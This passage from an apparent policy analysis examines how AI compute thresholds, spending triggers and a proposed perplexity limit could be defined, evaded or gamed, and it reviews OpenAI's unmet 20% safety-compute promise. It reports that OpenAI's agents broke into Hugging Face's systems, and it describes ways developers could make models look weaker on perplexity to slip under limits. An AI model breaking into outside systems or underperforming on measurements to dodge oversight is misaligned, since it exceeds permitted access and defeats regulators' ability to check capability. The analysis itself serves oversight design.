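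Ball sees two ways for a threshold to fail as computing becomes cheaper and methods improve. If the government keeps raising it, only the largest developers have to comply, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If the government leaves it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. He mentions a Cohere model that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about one eighteenth as many parameters.

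His later essay, *Hyperdimensional's Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, describes how a developer could avoid rules that require data centres to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a large model. The developer could split the training run among three or four data centres and stay below the threshold at each. Ball acknowledges that this is technically difficult and that nobody knew whether it would work across data centres with different owners.

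These objections are weaker against a threshold that only triggers reporting. The leading developers wanted so much compute in 2026 that probably few would accept a worse model just to avoid paperwork. Ball would still allow reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and he calls thresholds a plausible first draft.

His argument about incentives applies more strongly to a ceiling, because a developer at its limit can improve its models only by using compute better or finding other inputs. A fee or a permit has a similar effect because it makes every operation more expensive. Bornstein and Bedi want permits for this reason, but the same incentive could defeat a limit meant to slow dangerous capabilities.

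### Duties on the whole company

As an alternative, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that safety duties should apply to a company because of what it spends, whether or not any of its models crosses a compute threshold. Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. They would allow other triggers, such as spending on compute alone.

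Supporters of regulating the whole company argue that many of the risks do not come from a single model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a spy might steal a powerful training method. A company might also run hundreds of small models together and produce a system more dangerous than any one of them. A rule for the whole company can cover its security, its staff and the models it uses only internally. It also avoids disputes about how to count training compute and when a revised model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, with extra reports before major decisions, instead of making a disclosure for every new model.

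Evidence that a model is dangerous could also trigger duties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for such evidence. A company over the spending threshold has the same duties whatever its tests find, so it cannot escape them by testing less.

The American state laws already partly regulate the company as a whole, because their heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue as well as on a model's training compute. A research company that spent $3 billion a year but sold almost nothing would escape the revenue test, but not a threshold based on research spending.

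A company that spent $2.7 billion a year on research could respond by dividing the work among three subsidiaries that spent $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, as they do in banking and labour law. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so it would be obvious if one suddenly split up.

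This answer is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent partners. A developer could pay a separate company for training data and record the cost as an ordinary purchase, or describe some of its research as customer support. With a threshold of $1 billion, these methods would help a company that spent $1.1 billion, which would need to move only about a tenth of its costs, but a company that spent $9 billion would have to disguise eight ninths of them. The companies that matter most therefore have little to gain from disguising costs if the threshold is well below what they spend.

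A $1 billion spending threshold would miss small companies, even if they became able to build models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

Their proposal also leaves open what the company must do. The possibilities they describe range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants undergo. A government could require companies above the spending trigger to devote a minimum share of their research budget to safety, but then the exact amount of research spending would matter again. If the share were one third, a company with a $9 billion research budget could classify $3 billion of it as something else. That would cut its safety obligation from $3 billion to $2 billion and still leave the company far above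 the $1 billion trigger.

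## Can a compute limit be defined so that it binds?

A developer can stay under a compute ceiling and still build the kind of model that the ceiling's authors wanted to prevent. It can leave some of its computing out of the count, or get the same capability from fewer operations. Good accounting rules can stop most of the omissions. They do much less about substitution, which is the stronger part of Dean Ball's case against counting compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting a different quantity. (Hidden data centres and smuggled chips would defeat any definition, and are a problem of detection.)

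### What goes into the count

Applying a compute limit requires deciding which operations count toward a model's compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers seven principles for deciding this. The principles are meant for thresholds, and the paper takes no position on any particular law. A ceiling requires the same decisions, with more at stake in each.

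Their main principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute that did not directly produce the final model. The count therefore includes preparing data, training a teacher model, and branches that the developer abandoned. It also includes operations that the model did not strictly need, such as multiplying by zero. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but this figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned.

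Suppose that a developer under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP has these entries in its records:

| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Counted by Casper and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to improve general ability | 1 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | 3 | Yes |
| Trial runs and abandoned branches | 2 | Yes |
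| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.5 | No |
| Another company's open model, used to write training examples | 4 | No |

If only the final run counts, the total is 7 × 10^25, which is below the ceiling. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues it is 1.45 × 10^26, or 45% over the ceiling. Aguirre's method would drop the abandoned branches but probably add the open model, for 1.65 × 10^26. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, are closer to the narrow count, since they cover end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. That would benefit the companies. The stricter proposal by Casper and colleagues is also tied to an organization with a position on the issue, because Schreier works at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, which funded the other two authors' fellowships.

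Counting abandoned branches toward a ceiling, unlike counting them toward a threshold, can discourage developers from discarding a worrying model. If a developer notices something worrying halfway through a run and starts again, the compute it has already used still counts against its allowance, so it may prefer to carry on and try to repair the model.

Casper and colleagues exempt from the compute count open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others. Nobody can reliably trace how much compute went into many of these, and anyone else can use them. But a developer could then publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart the count from zero. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count the compute behind anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months, and treat formal partners as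 a single developer. A company that waited seven months could still restart its count, but its rivals would also have the half-finished model.

Casper and colleagues also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing abusive images from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise every safety test would leave the developer less compute for training. But companies can describe ordinary product work as safety work, a practice known as "safetywashing". If a government imposed both a compute ceiling and a minimum for safety work, a developer that called 10^25 FLOP of capability training "safety research" could exclude it from the ceiling and also count it towards the minimum. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification, open to audit, showing that the work did not also make the model more capable. An honest developer might struggle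 to write one, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

Under their other principles, developers may estimate what they cannot measure, such as the compute behind their queries to another company's closed model, but must submit an itemised report that explains each estimate and exemption. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Data written by people, for example, takes almost no computing but costs much more than machine-generated data, which takes a lot. Regulators should also revise the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year, before new methods make them obsolete.

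Some ambiguity remains, as Casper and colleagues admit. If a research project takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and four later models use the results, a regulator could count all of that compute toward each model or a quarter of it. Counting all of it would discourage shared research, and dividing it would encourage developers to invent extra models to reduce the amount counted toward each.

### Avoision

Lawyers use the word *avoision* for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the concept to work out how companies might respond to the EU's AI Act. It includes only behaviour that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. This is avoidance as the opening section defines it, but a court might later decide it was evasion.

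They sort it by how far the company gets away from the law. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to compute limits:

| Aim | Precedent in another field | Possible response to a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the law's scope | After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead | Train a large model abroad and bring only its smaller student to market |
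| Qualify for an exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Register a training run as scientific research |
| Fall into a lighter category | Chrysler designed a car for 2001 so that American regulators would class it as a light truck | Stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold |

Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing this under the AI Act, most of which was not yet in force when they wrote. Their cases are therefore hypotheses supported by precedent. They identify a motive in estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 or add up to 17% to development costs. A compute ceiling would give companies a much stronger motive, because complying could mean giving up the model.

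Avoision weakens deterrence even when the regulator sees everything. If w is the probability that a court will call the conduct a breach, the expected penalty is pwF instead of pF. If detection is certain but the regulator would win only one case in five, a fine of $1.2 billion deters a developer only from conduct that saves it less than $240 million. A clearer definition can strengthen deterrence by raising w, but more inspectors cannot, because nothing is hidden. Courts sometimes clarify the rule themselves. For example, several American defendants claimed patent law's exemption for experiments while pursuing projects meant to make money, and they lost.

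### Models that another firm modifies

Two companies can also split the training of a model. If one trains it up to the limit and the other then trains it further, each can say that it stayed within the limit.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the compute threshold that applies to the original model. For a model with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and may change it.

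Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it allows more additional training for larger models. A company could add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 6 × 10^25 without becoming its provider, although that is nearly twice the amount that would bring a model trained from scratch under the systemic-risk rules. This rule would be too generous for a compute ceiling. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second added 2.9 × 10^25, the total would be 1.19 × 10^26. A ceiling of 10^26 would have to count all of the model's training, whoever did it, and the second company would need reliable figures from the first.

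California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model already trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that started from a smaller model would not have been covered, however much fine-tuning it did.

### Four substitutes for training compute

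Even a complete count measures only the compute the developer used. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four ways to get more capability from less training compute. They wrote with the AI Act and President Biden's executive order in mind, and the order was still in force at the time.

| Route | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed fix |
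|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | A measurable general improvement at about 14.4% of the original compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Uses existing models to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20–76% less compute | Add the saving back |
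| Extra inference | Lets the finished model compute for longer on each request | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces a hundredfold increase in training | Take inference into account |

The figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos take the error to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and treat any improvement smaller than about 2% as possible noise. To reduce the error by 2%, a developer must multiply its compute by

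0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

They round the 14.4% up to 15% and add up separate rounds of fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large round into several small ones. They would ignore fine-tuning below that level, and most fine-tuning is far below it. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to follow.

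Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could use the exemption to reach almost 1.15 × 10^26. That is a small excess compared with what the other three routes allow, but small amounts of fine-tuning occasionally make a large difference. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a report of one method that drastically improved a language model's performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

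Model reuse includes distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, and related methods that let the student surpass its teacher. Both Aguirre and Casper et al. would add the teacher's compute to the student's, while Pistillo and Villalobos would scale up the student's own compute. Suppose the teacher took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 2 × 10^25. Adding them gives 1.1 × 10^26, and multiplying the student's compute by ten gives 2 × 10^26. Either way, the student exceeds a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

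Scaling up the student's compute does not require knowing how the teacher was made, which a company that buys answers from a competitor's model may be unable to discover. But the factor is hard to choose. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones of equal performance. That implies a factor of 2.5, which would put the student at 5 × 10^25, well within the limit.

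Model expansion raises the same problem. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, adding back a saving of 20% gives 5 × 10^25, and adding back 76% gives about 1.7 × 10^26. Under a ceiling, the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the factor in court. The estimates would be weak evidence there because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, they come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

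Extra inference is the hardest method to cover with a limit on training compute. By one set of estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could roughly match one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than would normally be economical. In mathematics and coding, by the same estimates, inference might replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, but this would take five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute.

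If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the longer one costs between $1 and $10. A company with hundreds of millions of users could not afford that for every request, but it could easily afford it for a few thousand difficult problems in AI research, and somebody planning a cyberattack could afford it too. A training ceiling might therefore restrict ordinary products more than the uses that worry its supporters. A regulator cannot simply add inference to the count when training ends, because nobody knows at that point how long users will let the model run. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed would help with systems that must answer quickly, but a developer who can wait for an answer could let the model work for longer.

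### What researchers could still discover under a cap

The research that produces these savings also uses compute, so a cap on compute might slow the research that would otherwise weaken the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations.

He collected them from two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each one, he used the research that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the published experiments and the combined speed of the chips. He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under different limits.

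A *FLOP cap* limits the operations a researcher or company may use in a given period. One of his examples is 10^21 FLOP a month, slightly more than a single A100 could do at its full rated speed. A *hardware cap* limits the chips someone may own and use. His example of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s allows 16 A100s, or 5 of Nvidia's newer H100s.

He found that even a very strict cap of either kind would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The FLOP cap he tested equaled the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and the hardware cap was eight H100s. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one A100 could do in a day and a half at its full rated speed.

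Caps on total FLOP and caps on hardware stop different research. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways to do mathematically identical calculations and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. No FLOP cap would have prevented them. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Its inventors tested ZeRO, a method for sharing a model's memory among many chips, on hardware rated at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. A cap of eight H100s would have prevented that test but allowed the transformer, which needed only eight much older chips.

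Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is probably not the result he hoped for, since he would accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety. The study has errors in both directions. The true compute requirements were higher because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirms an idea at scale, but researchers with less compute would have economised and might have looked for different ideas. Barnett also had no access to the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and he left out post-training.

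Research has also been using more compute. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5 times a year, and the hardware used grew about 2.1 times. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of the 10^27 limit that Aguirre suggests for a training run. A government that wanted to slow research itself would have to ration ordinary experiments, and would then face the problems of inflated applications and hoarding.

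### How fast a fixed ceiling loosens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a ceiling of C permits what would have taken

C × g^t

at the start. With g = 3, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP permits after two years what once took 9 × 10^26. With g = 6, it permits what once took 36 × 10^26.

Barnett uses a rate of about 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, and the difference matters a great deal for a ceiling:

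| Yearly improvement | Equivalent of 10^26 FLOP after two years | Time until the ceiling is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | about 3 × 10^26 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | about 28 × 10^26 | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 36 × 10^26 | 1.3 years |

The rate may have risen since. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its pre-training results had improved much faster during the year. It attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, so the improvement can't be credited to efficiency alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A cautious regulator could therefore reasonably consider a figure of six times a year, but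 it is not established, because neither source gives an annual rate.

A regulator could lower the ceiling each year to compensate, but it would need to know g to lower it by the right amount. If g is 3 times a year, the ceiling should fall to a ninth of its original level after two years, and if g is 6 times a year, to a thirty-sixth. If the regulator assumed 3 and the true value was 6, the ceiling would in effect be four times looser after two years than it was at the start.

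### A limit on perplexity

A simpler approach would be to limit something closer to capability, such as *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability q to the token that actually comes next. The *log-perplexity* is the average of −ln q over the whole text, and a lower value means better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

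Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own scores on 22 November and argued that all developers should use the measure to compare models and set safety standards. He is OpenAI's chief scientist. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the main figures, to which the middle column adds the geometric mean of q:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
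|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as perplexity falls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it should take effect.

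A perplexity limit does not loosen when algorithms improve. A developer that reaches 0.70 with a tenth of the compute has still reached 0.70. The developer could check the score at intervals during pre-training and stop in time, although a regulator could not calculate it beforehand from the number of chips. The two kinds of limit cover different methods:

| Way to improve a model | Ceiling on training compute | Limit on perplexity |
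|---|---|---|
| Better pre-training algorithms | Does not restrict it | Restricts it |
| Distillation or model expansion | Restricts it only with a good accounting rule | Restricts it if it improves prediction |
| Training after pre-training | Restricts it if the rule counts it | Mostly does not restrict it |
| More inference | Does not restrict it | Does not restrict it |

### Comparing scores between companies

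David Manheim objected on the day of the proposal, pointing out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores and would seem closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln q of 1,050. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.84. If the other company's software divides it into 1,500, its model's log-perplexity is 0.70. A limit of 0.75 would forbid the second model and allow the first.

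The remedy is to divide by something that does not depend on the tokens, such as the passage's size in bytes. If the passage is 6,000 bytes long, both models score about 0.25 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft has also shown that companies can compare models directly, by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data with OpenAI's permission. It reported a score of 0.819. The comparison worked because both companies use the same tokens.

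Three OpenAI employees told Manheim that the company had made no specific proposal yet and that adjusting for tokens was not hard, and they are probably right about the second point. Manheim still thinks that a company acting in good faith should have dealt with the problem itself, instead of leaving its competitors to explain why the rule was unfair to them. His objection mainly shows that a per-token limit would be a bad first draft. A developer could also game the limit by switching to longer tokens to raise its score.

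OpenAI's evaluation text is a harder obstacle. The company's figures come from its private code, and Pachocki concedes that code was a poor guide to the general ability of older models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. A limit would need a common text that nobody had trained on, and the text would probably have to cover more than programming.

### How a developer could look worse

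Under a perplexity limit, a developer gains from a bad score, whereas developers usually gain from good scores on AI tests. This makes cheating easier, because almost anyone can make a model worse at one thing.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, and its perplexity would be infinite. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Subtler versions are easy to imagine. Take a model with a log-perplexity of 0.65, and suppose that its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to a random-looking 1% of tokens. Since −ln(0.000001) is about 13.8, its score becomes

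0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.78.

A model well past the 0.68–0.70 range would then appear to be below even the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training software and data, and try to restore hidden abilities with a little extra training. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating, but worry more about disputed cases, such as a company that changes its tokens, adds data that happens to worsen its score, or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Each can have an innocent reason, which makes it avoision of the kind Yew and colleagues describe.

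A model may also score badly without any manipulation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because a more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy also rises enough. Suppose a model chooses between two possible tokens, gives its choice a probability of 90% and is right 80% of the time. Its log-perplexity is 0.54. A second model is right 85% of the time but gives its choices a probability of 99%. It scores a worse 0.70, because log-perplexity heavily penalises confident errors. The more accurate model would therefore seem further from the limit. It is less clear whether this matters much for large pre-trained models.

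### Gains outside pre-training

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from outside pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for instance, makes a model more capable without lowering the score. OpenAI's history suggests these improvements are large. Mowshowitz observes that the published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period must have come from training after pre-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

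Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could produce a superhuman AI researcher from existing pre-trained models through post-training alone. That system could then probably design better successors despite the limit. They see this as a reason to supplement the limit with other rules, not to reject it.

They also worry about *overhang*, progress that developers have made but may not yet use. Under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year and the limit lasted 18 months, a developer would have methods about 5 times as efficient (3^1.5) ready on the day the limit ended, and a thief who stole them could use them sooner. Other limits have the same weakness. If a government makes companies move chips out of research, for example, they can later move them back. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm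 only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the delay prevents.

Overall, they think a limit on perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. They support it even as it stands, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would support it much more strongly if companies also limited their progress on pre-training algorithms, so that unused improvements did not pile up. Barnett's results suggest that a limit on algorithmic progress would be difficult to enforce. About half of the innovations he studied needed so little compute that a regulator could not detect the work from the number of chips, and would have to inspect what researchers were doing.

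Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, would rather cap compute. His second choice would be delays before companies use new models. He wants to limit AI research, because a limit on finished models lets the research continue. Manheim replied that a pre-trained model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a rule covering only pre-training would be insufficient. He would start by stopping all training until companies had agreed on the rules.

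Much of this disagreement is about facts that developers could supply. Each leading company could give independent evaluators a full account of the compute behind its models, counted in the same way, and let them measure every pre-trained model in bits per byte on the same unseen text. The evaluators would then test the finished models for dangerous capabilities, using equal amounts of inference, and repeat the tests two years later. If the best models made with 10^26 FLOP by then had abilities that once took 9 or 36 times as much compute, a fixed compute ceiling would have stopped binding within two years. If models with equal scores in bits per byte had roughly equal abilities across companies, perplexity would be the better quantity to limit. If the abilities of those models differed as widely as those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a developer could obey either limit and still build a model with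 the capabilities it was meant to prevent.

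## Do promised or required safety shares and tests get delivered?

A developer can fail to meet a minimum requirement for safety work simply by not doing the work, whereas getting around a ceiling requires another way to build the forbidden model. Critics of production targets expect developers to skip the work, and the best-documented case in AI supports them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, and people who worked with the resulting safety team say it received a small fraction of that. But the promise was voluntary, and no regulator could fine OpenAI for breaking it. The evidence on binding requirements comes from car manufacturing and English health care.

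### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

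OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, is ambiguous about who would get the compute. Its opening summary mentions the new team and then dedicates the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. The main text dedicates the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and adds that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published one set of experiments, in which a weaker model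 supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

Most of these people told Kahn that the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. One said it had existed from the start. Sources also said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Similarly, Kornai's theory predicts that when officials ration an input, influence helps decide who gets it.

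Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* includes extracts from a 2026 report in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In the extracts, four people who worked on or closely with the team said that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

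The shortfall could be larger than the percentages suggest if the team's chips were older than the rest of the company's. For example, if the team had 2% of the company's chips, all of them A100s, and the rest were H100s, which perform about 3.2 times as many operations per second, the team would have had only about 0.6% of the company's computing power. Nobody has published the actual mix of chips.

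In the summer of 2024 OpenAI described the promise differently. Altman wrote on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. OpenAI also told a group of American senators that it had always intended the commitment to cover the whole company, not one team, and was still upholding it.

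The 2023 reference to many teams gives this account some support. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and now it spoke of safety in general. *Introducing Superalignment* had described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the existing work counts too, OpenAI could have met part of the promise with work it was already doing. Some coverage also misstated the promise. Windows Central quoted Altman's "at least 20%" but reported it as "up to 20%".

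### How much compute 20% would be

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% in each of the first three and most of the total in the last. The size of the promise also depends on whether the 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or to the compute it has each year.

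Suppose that the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total capacity then doubled every year. It would have 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The company would owe safety research the following:

| Reading of the promise | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
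| 20% of current compute every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of July 2023 compute every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of July 2023 compute every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of July 2023 compute for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading requires 15 times as much compute as the least generous ones if capacity doubles every year, and 40 times as much if it triples. Reading the promise as 20% of current compute was never very plausible, because OpenAI wrote "secured to date", but a reader who remembered only the headline figure would probably have expected that much.

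The Superalignment team existed for about ten months, all in the first year. If it received 1–2% of the company's compute, OpenAI fell far short of its promise under the first three readings. It did not break the promise under the last reading, which lets the company leave almost everything until July 2027. By then the remaining 17 units would be only about 2% of the compute the company had, although the promise sounded like a fifth of all of it.

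This makes it hard to call the episode evasion. OpenAI under-delivered to the team it had introduced alongside the promise, and refused requests while the team was far below 20%. But it may not have broken the literal wording, and it had no legal duty to anyone. A statute with the same wording would be almost impossible to enforce before its final year.

OpenAI also had little to lose. The promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to the New Yorker extracts. If $1 billion were spread evenly over four years, ten months' share would be about $208 million, and a team that received a tenth of its share would have gone without about $187 million of computing. In the condition S > pF, detection (p) was nearly certain, since people who left the company could tell journalists. But the penalty (F) was only whatever OpenAI lost in trust and staff, because there was no fine.

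Some of that loss was real. Leike told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so breaking it presumably made some researchers more likely to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained by August. Those who left also had other reasons, including the fight over Altman's dismissal. Losing staff did not make OpenAI give the team its compute. A legal minimum with a large penalty would give a company a stronger reason to comply, but this episode provides no evidence on whether it would be enough.

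### What OpenAI moved in 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. These steps were also voluntary. The shift in resources came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was also worried that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

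OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Other work had to move to more secure computing environments before it could resume, and the company prioritized moving safety and alignment research. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, the safety team had struggled to get any extra compute.

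OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, in which software checks a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. The 2023 promise had the same number but measured something different. If monitored inference took 25 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring would use another 5. The post does not give the share of compute that went to alignment research.

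It is hard to say whether monitoring should count towards a safety floor, because it can stop a dangerous act but the company also needs it to keep its own agents from damaging its systems. The compute used for monitoring also grows automatically as the company runs more agents. In the example above, the company had 800 units of compute in the last year of its promise. If a tenth of that were monitored inference, monitoring would take 16 units, nearly all of the 17 the company still owed under the most lenient reading. It could then meet a promise about alignment research with almost no additional research.

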